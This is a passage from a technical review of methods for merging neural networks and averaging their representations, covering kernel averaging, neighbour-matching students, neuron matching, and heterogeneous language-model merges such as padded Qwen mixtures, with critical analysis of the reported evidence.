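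Such a method can recover the right pairs only if the two sets of vectors have similar and distinctive shapes. If one set is a rotated copy of the other and has no symmetry, only one rotation aligns them. If the vectors form a square, four rotations fit equally well, so the right one can't be identified. Successful translation between text models is therefore good evidence of shared geometry. The evidence is weaker between images and text, because Koepke and colleagues point out that blind matching has worked in restricted settings, such as datasets with a hundred classes, but has not scaled to realistic collections.

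### What agreement would merging need?

The methods of combining networks need very different kinds of agreement:

| Method | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| Ensemble | The meaning of the outputs |
| Averaging weights when the networks do not interfere | The meaning of the outputs |
| Stitching | The information that later layers use, up to a linear map |
| Averaging kernels | Most neighbours, if the average is to preserve them |
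| Averaging activations after a rotation | Distances, and a readout that suits both networks |
| Averaging weights after alignment | Neurons or directions, in every layer |

High similarity scores are weak evidence that aligned weights can be averaged. Most published scores come from the best pair of layers, which may lie at different depths, but weight averaging combines layers at the same depth. Two layers with identical kernels may also differ by a rotation that cannot be undone in the weights without changing what the network computes, because the layers are non-linear.

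For kernel averaging, neighbour overlap is more informative. Suppose photo j is among the k nearest neighbours of photo i in both models, and photo l is in neither list. Then j is closer to i than l is in both models:

d_A(i, j)² < d_A(i, l)² and d_B(i, j)² < d_B(i, l)²

If photo j is among a given photo's k nearest neighbours in both models and photo l is in neither list, then j is closer than l in both. Averaging the two kernels averages their squared distances, so j remains closer. Only a photo that appears in just one of the lists can replace a shared neighbour. If the models agree on all k neighbours, the average kernel has the same ones.

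With an overlap of 0.5 and k = 10, each photo has five shared neighbours and ten others that appear in only one list. Which of these photos end up closest after averaging depends on their distances, so the scaling of the two kernels matters. With an overlap of 0.14, there are typically one or two shared neighbours and about 17 that appear in only one list, so the shared neighbours do little to constrain the average. Two vision models or two language models are therefore much better candidates for kernel averaging than a vision model and a language model. Whether the average ranks the unshared neighbours better than either original kernel depends on how the two models' errors differ, which similarity scores do not measure.

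## Does averaging representations produce a better model?

In work for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether averaging kernels helps by averaging the kernels of real networks and training a new network to match the result. They report "consistent gains in performance", but their abstract gives no datasets, architectures, figures or baselines, so it is unclear how large the gains were or which model the new network improved on.

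Averaging representations has been compared to averaging circles that several artists drew by hand. Each drawing is slightly wrong, but the average can look almost perfect if the artists make their mistakes in different places.

### The kernel-averaging experiment

The abstract gives the outline of the procedure. The last step and the costs are what such a method would normally involve.

1. Split the training data into disjoint, skewed parts, and train a model on each part from its own random start. This takes a full training run for each model.
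2. Run every model on the same inputs and record the representations. This takes one pass per model and no labels, but there must be some inputs that all the models can process.
3. Compute each model's kernel and average the kernels entry by entry. The arithmetic is cheap, but a full kernel for 50,000 photographs has 2.5 billion entries and takes up about 10 gigabytes. Working in batches of 256 photographs needs only 65,536 entries at a time.
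4. Train a student network so that each input's nearest neighbours match those in the average kernel. This takes another training run, again without labels.
5. Test the student. If it is to classify images, it first needs a readout trained on labelled examples.

The source of the labels in the last step matters a great deal. If the student's readout learns from labels for every part of the data, the student has an advantage over every parent even without averaging.

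Wang and colleagues found that the average kernel moved towards the kernel of a more accurate model. This has a plausible explanation when the training data are skewed. Suppose one model was trained mostly on vehicles and another mostly on animals. In the vehicle model, the squared distance is 1 between two vans and 4 between a van and a lorry. In the animal model, which doesn't separate vans from lorries, both distances are 2. The averages are 1.5 and 3, so two vans are still closer together than a van and a lorry. Similarly, the average keeps the animal model's separation of cats from dogs, so the average kernel can be better than either model's own.

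The animal model does more harm if it sorts vehicles by something irrelevant, such as colour. It might put two vans of different colours at a squared distance of 6, and a van and a lorry of the same colour at 1. The averages are then 3.5 and 2.5, so the van ends up closer to the lorry than to the other van. Plain averaging therefore works better when one model has learned nothing about a subject than when it has learned something misleading.

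### Training a student on neighbours

The student cannot learn from mKNN directly because a small change to its weights usually leaves every list of neighbours unchanged, so the score doesn't show how to adjust them. Wang and colleagues used a differentiable version, which changes smoothly. Three of them had already worked on such a loss with Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)* (2025), though the 2026 experiment may use a different form.

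In the 2025 version, each representation first gets rescaled to length 1. For every input i in a batch, the loss takes the k nearest neighbours and turns their similarities into probabilities:

P_ij = exp(K_ij/τ) / Σ_l exp(K_il/τ)

K_ij is the dot product for inputs i and j, the sum runs over the k neighbours of i, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the closest ones dominate. If Q_ij are the same probabilities for the student, the loss for input i is

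Σ_j P_ij log(P_ij/Q_ij)

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. For example, if two neighbours have values of K_ij/τ of 2 and 1 in the teacher, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. A student that puts both at the same distance gives each 0.5, and its loss is 0.11. (If one of the teacher's neighbours is missing from the student's list altogether, the loss is infinite, so in practice the cut-off has to be gradual.)

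The formula uses only the entries of a kernel, so an average kernel can replace the teacher even though no single network produced it.

The batch size limits what the student can learn. Subramaniam and colleagues used batches of 256. Because ImageNet has a thousand classes, about three quarters of the photographs in a random batch of that size are the only ones from their class. Their nearest neighbours are only loosely related pictures, so each batch carries mostly coarse information.

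The loss also has a property that affects the claim about a shared basin. Writing S for the student's kernel, we can expand it as

Σ_j P_ij log P_ij − (1/τ) Σ_j P_ij S_ij + log Σ_j exp(S_ij/τ)

The first term does not depend on the student, the second is linear in the student's kernel S, and the third is convex in S. The loss is therefore convex in S for any teacher, as long as the lists of neighbours stay fixed. If Wang and colleagues measured their convex similarity landscape with a loss like this one, only changes in those lists could have made it non-convex. The landscape could not have had separate peaks under CKA either.

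### Older versions of the recipe

Earlier methods also trained a student on the relations between inputs. In 2019, Park and colleagues trained students to reproduce the distances and angles between a teacher's representations, and Tung and Mori trained students to reproduce the similarities between the inputs in each batch. Both methods work even when teacher and student have different widths.

Research on federated learning extended this to several teachers. In federated learning, participants train models on private data, and a server combines what the models learned without seeing the data. In *Towards Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Representation Learning* (2021), each participant's model computes a similarity matrix on a public dataset. The server combines the matrices and trains a student model to match the combined matrix. The participants can use different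 architectures and never send their weights.

*Generalizable Heterogeneous Federated Cross-Correlation and Instance Similarity Learning* (2023) takes a plain average of the participants' matrices on unlabelled public data, much as the 2026 experiment does. It then trains each participant's model towards that average, so the number of models stays the same.

The recipe is therefore at least five years old. The 2026 work adds the comparison with a more accurate model and the interpretation of the result as a shared loss basin.

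*FedAFD* (2026) averages the representations instead of the similarities between them. For each public example, it gives more weight to a participant whose representation is close to the server's representation of that example and easy to tell apart from those of unrelated examples. Such weights could help in the van example, where a plain average gives the animal model as much influence over vehicles as the vehicle model. But they also favour participants that already agree with the server, and the server might be wrong.

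Some evidence suggests that averaging gets harder as models specialise. Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024) found that averaging the intermediate features of fine-tuned models worked poorly on new tasks, and used CKA to show that the models' representations had diverged. CKA ignores rotations, so misaligned neurons cannot be the whole explanation. The kernels themselves had diverged, so averaging kernels instead of features would not avoid the disagreement.

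### Merging spaces through anchors

*From Charts to Atlas* averages relative representations, which list an input's similarities to anchor inputs, so its method is close to kernel averaging. Crisostomi and colleagues divided the classes of CIFAR-100 into tasks that shared some classes, and trained a model on each task. They represented each image from a shared class by the average of its representations in all the models, and every other image by its representation in the one model trained on its class.

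In an experiment with 20 shared classes and 16 small networks trained from scratch, a classifier trained on the merged representation space reached 72% accuracy, compared with 39% for a single network trained on all the data. The merged space was similar to the single network's, with a CKA of 0.80.

Most of the gain seems to have come from leaked class information. Different models produce recognisably different representations, so an image's representation shows which model produced it and therefore which few classes the image could belong to. To test this explanation, Crisostomi and colleagues used two models with no classes in common. They gave the task each image came from to a classifier that used the single network's representations, and its accuracy rose to about the level achieved with the merged space. Someone with a new photograph would not have this information, because they would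 not know which model to run.

They also tried a split much like the one in the 2026 experiment. One model trained on 80% of the images from half the classes and 20% of those from the other half, and a second trained on the rest. The merged space had a CKA of 0.83 to 0.87 with the space of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, and a classifier on the merged space was about as accurate as that network. But the two models had no training images in common, so each image had only one representation and nothing was averaged. Pooling the two models' original representations, without any anchors, gave the same accuracy.

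This experiment therefore shows that two models trained on skewed data can together hold about as much information as one trained on all the data, but not that averaging can combine that information. In a proper test, every parent has to process every input, which also removes the footprints.

### When errors cancel

In *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024) ran an experiment that closely resembles the artists and their circle. They trained small networks on data in which only the hue varied. Hues form a circle, from red through green and blue back to red, but each network had to represent them along a line. Each network therefore had to cut the circle somewhere, which placed the hues on either side of the cut far apart.

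For each network, Murphy and colleagues made a table of how much the representations of every pair of hues overlapped. They then placed the hues in a new two-dimensional space and moved them to make their table of overlaps as similar as possible, on average, to the networks' tables. The more networks they used, the closer the result came to an unbroken circle. Once they had the tables, they no longer needed the networks or the data.

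A simple average shows why this can work. If ten networks each cut the hue circle in a different place, at most one of them separates any two neighbouring hues, so the average keeps at least nine tenths of their usual similarity. If all ten cut it between red and orange, the average has the same cut. Murphy and colleagues assume that the flaws vary at random between training runs and acknowledge that this "need not be true". Their method gives positions only for the hues they started with, and does not produce a network that can place new ones.

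For larger groups of models, CKA gives a way to see how far errors cancel. Suppose n kernels, scaled to the same length, each have a CKA of a with some ideal kernel T and a CKA of c with each other. Then

CKA(average, T) = a√(n / (1 + (n − 1)c))

If the models' errors are uncorrelated, c equals a². With a = 0.6 and c = 0.36, the average reaches 0.73 with two models and 0.92 with ten, and approaches 1 as more are added. If the models share some of their errors, c is higher. With the same a and c = 0.6, the average of ten models reaches only 0.75, and adding more cannot raise it above about 0.77.

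Training on differently skewed data should make the models' errors more varied, which favours averaging, but it also makes each parent model worse. The abstract does not give the number of models or how similar they were, so we cannot tell how much averaging could have cancelled their errors.

### What the student should be compared with

Several things besides averaging could improve the student's performance. Four controls would help separate these causes, but the abstract mentions none of them.

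| Control | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Average the kernels of untrained networks | Whether the convex landscape and the gain depend on anything the parents learned |
| Train a student on one parent's kernel | Whether averaging adds anything to matching a single network |
| Distil the ensemble's outputs into a student | Whether matching kernels is better than matching predictions |
| Train a student on the pooled data | Whether the student does better than a network that simply sees all the data |

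All the students would need the same design, the same inputs and the same amount of training.

Subramaniam and colleagues tried the first two ideas with a single teacher, which they call a guide. Their method replaces the guide's layers one after another with layers of a different design, training the new layers at each stage to match the guide's representations. The finished network then trains on the task in the usual way. The table shows their results with the neighbour loss, giving ImageNet accuracy for the image models and perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) for the language models. The networks without a guide trained for the same total number of steps.

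| Guide and new network | No guide | Untrained guide | Trained guide | Trained guide's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to a fully connected network | 40.0% | 60.9% | 60.3% | 69.7% |
| DINOv2 to a version without attention | 68.7% | 68.2% | 73.0% | 81.0% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| GPT-2 to a recurrent network | 119.4 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 37.5 |
| GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small | 28.0 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 22.1 |

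Matching one trained guide helped in every case, without any averaging. More surprisingly, an untrained guide did about as well in three of the five. Even with random weights, a network's design makes it treat some inputs as more alike than others, and the student seems to benefit from learning this. DINOv2 is the clearest exception, since only the trained guide helped there. (The paper gives exactly the same result and margin of error, 73.02 ± 0.84, for DINOv2 and ResNet-50, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

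These experiments changed the network's design, which probably makes a teacher more useful than it would be to a student that is easy to train. They still show that a student can do much better than it would with ordinary training, even when its teacher is untrained. However, no student matched its trained teacher. If the 2026 experiment measured gains over a student without a teacher, the student might still be worse than its best parent.

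When Subramaniam and colleagues distilled outputs in the same layer-by-layer procedure, it worked about as well as matching representations with CKA, provided the guide was trained. The main exception was converting GPT-2 to a recurrent network, where matching representations worked much better. With an untrained guide, distillation did worse than using no guide.

Measuring the distilled student's representations would also help, because two networks can give similar answers and still arrange their inputs differently. In one comparison in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), a student trained to match its teacher's output probabilities scored 0.62 on a similarity measure based on CCA, and some classes had different neighbours from those in the teacher. A student trained to match the teacher's logits scored 0.99. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with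 Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) changes a vision transformer's weights while holding its outputs fixed on 256 photographs, until its mKNN with the original network is lower than that of any independently trained model in the comparison. If a student distilled from the ensemble performed as well as one trained on the average kernel, but had a much lower mKNN with that kernel, similarity to the kernel would be unlikely to explain the gain.

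The pooled-data control is the most demanding. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of model merging, training one model on all the tasks often beats both ensembles and merged models, and serves as a practical upper limit for them. If the student trains on labelled examples from every part of the data, pooled training is an alternative that takes less compute, and kernel averaging has to beat it. If the parts must stay private, nobody could train the pooled model in practice, and the useful measure is how much of the gap between the best parent and the pooled model the student closes.

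## Can models with different architectures or training data be merged?

Researchers have merged the weights of networks trained on different data, networks of different sizes, and language models from different families. Some of these merges combine the working computations of two networks into one network. Others make only a small change to one model, which can be useful even if the two models don't share a loss basin.

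### Different mixtures of the same classes

The easiest case is merging two networks trained on the same classes in different proportions. *Git Re-Basin* trained one ResNet on 20% of the CIFAR-100 images from the first fifty classes and 80% of those from the other fifty, and a second ResNet on the remaining images. After weight matching, the averaged network had a lower test loss on the full dataset than either parent, but it did worse than both an ensemble of the two and a single network trained on all the data.

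Weight matching needs no data or training, so this merge takes almost no compute. The averaged network's confidence also matched its accuracy better than its parents' did, so some of the fall in loss may reflect less overconfidence rather than more correct answers. Still, the low loss halfway along the line between the two reordered networks is evidence that they shared a basin. Both had to recognise all hundred classes, so most neurons in one probably had a rough counterpart in the other.

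### Making room for unshared features

A neuron in one network is less likely to have a counterpart in the other when the two networks have learned different classes. Suppose network A is trained only on vehicles and has two neurons that respond to wheels, while network B is trained only on animals and has two neurons that respond to fur. One-to-one matching has to pair each wheel neuron with a fur neuron, and averaging each pair degrades both features.

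Stoica, Bolya and colleagues (2023), in *ZipIt!*, allowed neurons from the same network to merge with each other as well. At each layer, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Run both networks on the same images, and put their neurons into one list of 2n.
2. Compute the correlation between every two neurons in the list, including two from the same network.
3. Merge the most strongly correlated neurons first, and continue until n remain.
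4. Adjust the next layer so that it reads a merged neuron wherever it used to read one of the originals.

In the example, the two wheel neurons merge into one and the two fur neurons merge into another, with almost nothing lost.

The merged weights of a layer have the form

W = M_A W_A U_A + M_B W_B U_B

where U_A and U_B turn the merged activations back into approximate versions of each parent's activations, and M_A and M_B combine the parents' outputs into merged neurons. Plain averaging is the case in which both U's are the identity matrix and both M's are half of it.

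*ZipIt!* merges two networks without training, though it needs images to run through them, and it gives the networks equal weight. Stoica and colleagues report improvements of 20–60% over earlier methods for models trained on different tasks. The method can also merge only the earlier layers and keep the later ones separate, which preserves more accuracy but, like an ensemble, takes more compute.

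A successful *ZipIt!* merge is weak evidence of a shared basin. Merging two neurons within the same network usually changes that network's function, so the merged network does not lie on the straight line between functionally equivalent versions of the two parents. A successful merge mainly shows that each network has redundant neurons.

*Foldable SuperNets* (Kinderman, Hubara and colleagues, 2024) studied a harder case, merging transformers trained from different random starts on different tasks. It found that existing merging methods failed badly and that distillation did much better. The paper's own method uses the same formula as *ZipIt!* but learns the M's and U's. It freezes both parents' weights inside one large network, the supernet, and trains the M's and U's so that the parents' features can be reconstructed from the merged ones. Nothing non-linear separates an M from the weights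 next to it, so multiplying the tables together after training folds the supernet back to the size of one parent.

The folded network did better than a distilled student, especially when data were scarce, and took similar resources to train. But the formula can produce almost any weights. If W_A is invertible, for instance, setting U_A to the identity, M_A to W*W_A⁻¹ and B's share to zero gives any target weights W*. Training could therefore have made two incompatible parents look mergeable. I would class the method as a form of distillation that starts from the parents' weights, and its success does not depend on a shared basin.

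### Adding weights instead of averaging them

Two computations can run side by side in a network with spare capacity, without merging neurons, if each original network's weights are orthogonal to the other's activations (reciprocal orthogonality). Ito and colleagues combined networks trained on different datasets by applying their interference-reducing neuron order and adding the weights instead of averaging them.

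To see why adding weights can work, suppose each input has two numbers, and only the first varies in network A's data and only the second in network B's. Weight decay shrinks any weight that the data don't use, so A learns the weights (3, 0) and B learns (0, 2). Their sum, (3, 2), works for both datasets without weakening either weight. Without weight decay, A's second weight might stay at its random starting value, say 0.7, which would change the merged network's answers on B's data. Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori (2026) proved a result of this kind for shallow ReLU networks and deep linear ones, assuming weight decay and nearly perpendicular inputs from the two datasets. Ito and colleagues order the neurons to try to get the same separation inside the hidden layers, where the data don't guarantee it.

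In one experiment, a classifier was trained on five of CIFAR-10's classes and another on the other five. For ResNet-20s of 16 times the standard width, adding the two classifiers' weights together gave a model with 83.25% accuracy on all the test images. An ensemble of the two reached 79.51%, and MuDSC-Align, an earlier method that matches neurons by both weights and activations, reached 65.31%.

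These figures are less impressive than they would be for ordinary ten-class accuracy. Each network has only five outputs, and the merged network keeps five, so two classes share each output. An image of an aeroplane or a dog counts as correctly classified if the first output is highest, so the network never has to tell them apart. A classifier that was perfect on its own five classes and guessed on the others would score 60%. MuDSC-Align's result is only slightly above that, while a score of 83% requires retaining much of what both parents learned.

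The table gives the test loss for all three experiments. The first used one simple network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and another trained on images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

| Networks and data | Plain average | Weight matching | MuDSC-Align | New order, weights added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple networks, digits and clothing | 1.86 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.19 |
| VGG-11, split CIFAR-10 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.14 | 0.80 |
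| ResNet-20 (16× width), split CIFAR-10 | 1.16 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

Weight matching gave lower accuracy than plain averaging in all three cases. Bringing the weights closer together seems to hurt accuracy when the networks need different features.

However, the comparison changes both the neuron ordering and how the weights are combined, since the earlier methods all averaged the weights and the new one added them. In a ReLU network without bias terms, adding instead of averaging would not affect which class wins, because it only doubles every layer. Real networks have bias terms, though, and adding avoids the uneven shrinking that averaging causes. Part of the advantage could therefore come from adding, although the new ordering also beat weight matching in most of the earlier experiments, where both methods averaged.

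Neither version of the method trains the merged network, and one chooses the order without data. The result is good evidence that one network can hold two separately learned computations, but this could be true even if the parents represented nothing alike. The ResNets also needed a lot of extra width, and all the networks were image classifiers.

### Giving a small transformer the shape of a large one

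Networks of different widths have weight matrices of different sizes, so their weights can't be linearly interpolated until one network is resized to match the other. A small transformer can usually be enlarged without changing what it computes.

Suppose the small model's residual stream has d entries and the large model's has D. Let Q be a table with D rows and d columns that satisfies QᵀQ = I. It places the small vector x inside the larger space without changing its length. The simplest choice copies x and adds zeros. RMSNorm depends on the number of entries, so in the larger space it gives

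√D Qx/|x| = √(D/d) × QN(x)

where N(x) is the small model's normalised vector. Replacing the weights W_in that read the stream with √(d/D) W_in Qᵀ cancels the extra factor, and replacing the weights W_out that write to it with QW_out puts the results in the right place. New feed-forward neurons and attention heads get weights of zero. So does a whole new layer, which then adds nothing to the stream and passes it on unchanged.

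This gives the small model the same shape as the large one, so one can align and average the two as before. Theus and colleagues report that their alignment, which exploits a transformer's symmetries, also extends to vision transformers of different widths. The learned parts of the alignment need training data, as they do for equal widths. A low barrier found this way is stronger evidence of a shared basin than the other results for mismatched architectures, because both endpoints of the interpolation are working models that compute the same functions as the originals. However, this evidence covers small image models that differ in width, not language models from different families.

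### Mixing a few per cent of one Qwen model into another

Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, tried the same kind of enlargement on published Qwen language models, but without alignment. They padded the smaller model with zeros and mixed its weights with the larger model's. They also tried the reverse, cutting the larger model down to the smaller one's shape by keeping only its first layers and the first rows and columns of its weight matrices. Neither procedure uses data or training.

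Padding worked as intended. The enlarged Qwen2.5-14B solved 88.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 87.8% for the original. Mixing it with Qwen2.5-32B gave good results only when one model strongly dominated:

| Share of the 32B model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88.0% |
| 10% | 80.6% |
| 20% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 70% | 45.0% |
| 80% | 86.0% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
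| 100% | 90.1% |

The equal mixture solved almost nothing, so the barrier between these two models is about as high as it could be. This is unsurprising, because nobody had matched the neurons and the padding pairs layers by number, starting from the first. The small model's last layer, which prepares the answer, is therefore mixed with a layer of the large model that still has several layers after it. Even at 90%, the mixture did not reliably follow the required answer format. When only answers in that format counted, its accuracy was 67.9%, against 80.2% for the 32B model.

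Fan and colleagues focused on mixtures with 2% or 4% of one model. They report that the average score over 16 benchmarks rose from 0.7424 for the 32B model to 0.7525 for the merged one, but the higher average uses the best result on each benchmark from four different mixtures. For example, the instruction-following score comes from a mixture with 96% of the large model, while the score on COPA, a test of cause and effect, comes from one with 98% of the small model. The best single mixture averaged 0.7481.

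The same thing happens in all their comparisons. The first three rows below come from padding the smaller model, and the last four from cutting down the larger one. "Main model" means the stronger parent when padding, and the smaller model when cutting down.

| Models | Main model alone | Reported merged score | Best single mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B and 32B | 0.7424 | 0.7525 | 0.7481 |
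| Qwen3, 4B and 8B | 0.6848 | 0.7016 | 0.6927 |
| Qwen3, 14B and 32B | 0.7474 | 0.7744 | 0.7610 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B and cut 32B | 0.5459 | 0.5716 | 0.5554 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B and cut 32B | 0.7045 | 0.7161 | 0.7086 |
| Qwen3, 4B and cut 8B | 0.6277 | 0.6369 | 0.6292 |
| Qwen3, 14B and cut 32B | 0.7515 | 0.7591 | 0.7558 |

Choosing the best of several scores on the test questions raises the average even if the mixtures' scores differ only by chance. This also inflates the last column, but much less, because there the ratio is chosen once instead of 16 times.

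The remaining gains are small compared with the variation between measurements. The unmodified Qwen3-14B averages 0.7427 in one of the study's tables and 0.7515 in another, mainly because its scores on two coding tests differ. That difference of 0.0088 is larger than the best mixture's gain of 0.0057 for the main Qwen2.5 pair. Nearly all of that gain came from three of the 16 benchmarks, including COPA, where it amounted to two questions out of a hundred.

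Fan and colleagues tested whether random changes to the weights would help as much, but for a different pair of models. They compared adding 2% of the cut-down 32B model to Qwen2.5-3B with adding random noise of a similar size and with only rescaling the 3B model's weights. The merged model did best on all six benchmarks in the comparison. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the original model scored 64.3%, the noisy one 65.7% and the merged one 72.6%. On GSM8K, the scores were 65.7%, 68.1% and 70.3%, so noise alone produced about half of the improvement.

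All six were benchmarks on which this merged model had improved. On a coding test outside the comparison, the same merge lowered the score from 43.9% to 36.7%. One further check, with 2% noise, used the Qwen3 14B and 32B pair. Instruction following rose from 46.5% to 48.2% with noise and to 53.6% with the merge. The other model's weights therefore seem more useful than noise for some tasks, but the controls don't establish an overall improvement.

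Even a solid improvement would reveal little about a shared basin. Let δ be the difference between the two models' weights and ε the small share of the second model. Then

L(θ + εδ) ≈ L(θ) + ε(g · δ) + ½ε² δᵀHδ

where g is the slope of the loss at the first model and H describes its curvature there. If the slope along δ is negative, a small enough step lowers the loss, whatever lies further along the line. About half of all random directions have a negative slope for any one task, unless the model is exactly at a minimum for it.

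The 32B model, cut to the shape of the 14B model, solved only 1.1% of GSM8K problems on its own. It performed too poorly to have a basin that the 14B model could share, yet mixing a little of it into the 14B model still raised some scores.

### Borrowing weights from neurons with similar activations

Padding ignores which neurons do similar jobs. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, used activations to find out, and then used the answer to change the weights of a small "target" model with those of a larger "source". Most of their targets were versions of Llama with a billion weights, adapted to a language such as Malay or Thai. The method has six steps:

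1. Run both models on about 2,000 texts in the target's language or subject, and record their activations.
2. For every pair of layers, one from each model, compute the correlation between each target neuron and each source neuron.
3. Use optimal transport to turn these correlations into a table of shares, Q. Each target neuron draws mostly on the source neurons that behave like it, and every source neuron gets used equally overall.
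4. Do the same for whole layers, so that each target layer draws on a mixture of source layers with shares P.
5. Translate the source's weights into the target's neurons, and move the target's weights a small way towards the result.
6. If desired, train the target further, with the borrowed part frozen.

For a target layer ℓ with weights W_A and source layers m with weights W_m, the change is

W_new = W_A + α × mask × [Σ_m P_ℓm Q_out W_m Q_inᵀ − W_A]

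The product Q_out W_m Q_inᵀ can be read as converting a target activation into the source's neurons, applying the source's weights and converting the result back. The mask limits the change to the 128 most active neurons in each part of a layer. The best values of α were about 0.05 to 0.15, so even those neurons keep most of their original weights.

(There is a problem with the scale. As the paper defines them, the shares for one neuron add up to 1/n instead of 1, where n is the number of target neurons. The borrowed weights would then be far too small to matter, and the formula would mostly shrink the chosen neurons by the factor 1 − α. The code may rescale the shares, but comparing the method with a model whose chosen neurons simply shrink would remove the doubt.)

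On a Malay exam, the target model's average over five subject groups rose from 41.7% to 44.5% without further training and to 46.5% after further training. Other results were less convincing. The Cantonese model rose from 25.3%, about chance on four-option questions, to 27.4%. A medical model's average improved only after training.

Cui and colleagues also found that the merged and trained model did better than ordinary fine-tuning or distillation. However, they rescaled the scores within each domain before comparing the methods, so the results show the ranking more clearly than the size of the advantage.

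An experiment with sources of different sizes suggests that most of the gain does not come from a larger model's knowledge. After the extra training, the Malay average was 45.9% with a source of one billion weights, 46.5% with 8 billion and 46.9% with 32 billion. The smallest source provided about 80% of the largest one's improvement. It was the same size as the target and may have been close to the model from which the target was fine-tuned. If so, the merge partly undid that fine-tuning.

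The Llama models are not fully independent either. Meta said it made the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 by pruning the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and training the pruned model further, so some of their neurons may still correspond. The method does not depend entirely on this relationship, because it also improved the Malay and Indonesian models when Qwen2.5-7B was the source.

These results support the idea that separately trained language models contain neurons with correlated activations, but they do not show that loss stays low along a straight line between the models. The merge changes a small part of the target model by a small amount, and larger values of α made several results worse.

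### Transferring adapters between model families

*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents HeteroFusion, a method that transfers what a model learned in fine-tuning instead of mixing whole models. The models are Llama, Qwen and Mistral, each with LoRA adapters for tasks such as finding names in tweets or in users' questions about films. An adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where A projects the layer's input onto a few directions and B maps the result to a change in the layer's output.

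Adapters from two model families have different sizes and no common coordinates, so HeteroFusion matches them by role. It pairs layers by counting back from the end of each model. Unlike padding from the start, this at least pairs the layers that produce the answer. It also groups weight matrices that have the same function, such as the queries and keys of attention or the two sides of a feed-forward block.

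The matching only decides which adapters can inform which. A separate neural network, the transfer network, then does the translation. It cuts the adapters into blocks, filters out parts that look noisy, compares the target's blocks with those of the sources and predicts a change ΔB. The target's new adapter is

(B + αΔB)A

with A left as it was. The new adapter can therefore respond only to directions that the target's adapter already read. The factor α starts at 0.3 and changes during training. It scales the predicted change and is not a share of the other model's weights, so it isn't comparable with the mixing ratios above.

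The transfer network learns from 300 examples per task, or 1,800 for the six tasks in the main experiment. With Qwen adapters as sources and Llama as the target, the average F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, was 71.4. Tuning Llama directly on the same examples gave 67.6, and a distillation method called FuseLLM gave 63.2. Separate Llama adapters, each fully trained on one task, averaged 78.4.

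The comparison with direct tuning is the fairest because both methods used the same data. About 60% of HeteroFusion's advantage came from one task, labelling terms in manufacturing texts, and it was slightly worse on two of the six tasks. It is also unclear how much the source adapters contributed, because Chen and colleagues did not run the method with random or wrongly matched sources. Their evidence that matching was necessary was instead the score of the best single source expert, 36.5. Adding four adapters for irrelevant subjects lowered the average only from 71.4 to 70.6. This could mean that the filter works well, or that the transfer network learns much of what it needs from the 1,800 examples and does not rely heavily on the sources.

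The method provides no direct evidence about loss basins because it uses a trained network to produce a correction for Llama and never averages Llama's weights with Qwen's.

### Averaging compressed weights

Soro, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LS-Merge*, did average, but in a space that a neural network had learned. They cut each layer's weights into chunks and trained an autoencoder on them. Its encoder compresses the chunks into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder turns the code back into weights. To merge two models, one averages their codes and decodes the result:

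merged weights = D((1 − λ)z_A + λz_B)

where λ can be anything from 0 to 1. The training data are weights, so the method needs no text, but it does need an autoencoder good enough that a decoded model still works.

If the decoder were linear, averaging codes would be the same as averaging the decoded weights. Any advantage over averaging those weights must therefore come from the decoder's non-linearity. A straight path between the two models in latent space generally becomes a curved path in weight space, so a good result does not demonstrate LMC in weight space. This curved path has to be learned, like those between image classifiers.

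Models of different shapes can have separate encoders, and their codes must then be adjusted before averaging. Soro and colleagues first bring the codes to the same size, then use optimal transport to give the source's codes the same mean and spread as the target's. Suppose each code is a single number, the source's codes have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and the target's have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. A source code of 10 is two standard deviations above the source mean, so it becomes 5 + 2 = 7.

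This step makes the two sets of codes look alike overall, but it doesn't identify which weights do the same job. One could apply it just as well to the codes of an untrained model. Before the adjustment, the codes of Gemma and Llama models occupied separate regions, so the method creates the shared region in which the averaging takes place.

Soro and colleagues report that merging models of different sizes works better in the latent space than in weight space. But they also improved a single model by drawing several slightly different codes for it, averaging them and decoding the result. For the Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 32.2% on GSM8K and from 47.4% to 50.1% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Compressing and decoding the model without averaging already gave 31.3% and 49.0%. The 1-billion-weight version rose from 32.2% to 35.1% on MMLU. A merge of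 two different models therefore has to gain more than this before the improvement can be attributed to the second model.

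## Where does the analogy with weight averaging break?

Averaging two networks' weights gives a third network that can process any input, even if its answers are useless, whereas averaging their kernels gives a table of similarities for a fixed set of inputs. Getting a network from this table therefore requires training a student. The table also has no entries for other inputs and does not determine which answer goes with which input. Larger students, more inputs and some labels reduce these limitations. Other problems can arise when the original models solve a task in different ways, specialise too far or differ in quality.

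### Room in the student

Let X_A and X_B be the tables of two networks' activations at a layer of m neurons, with a row for each input. The rank of a table is the number of independent directions in it. A kernel has the same rank as the activations it comes from, so m neurons cannot produce a kernel of rank above m. The average kernel comes from the two networks' joined features, and its rank is

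rank(X_A) + rank(X_B) − s

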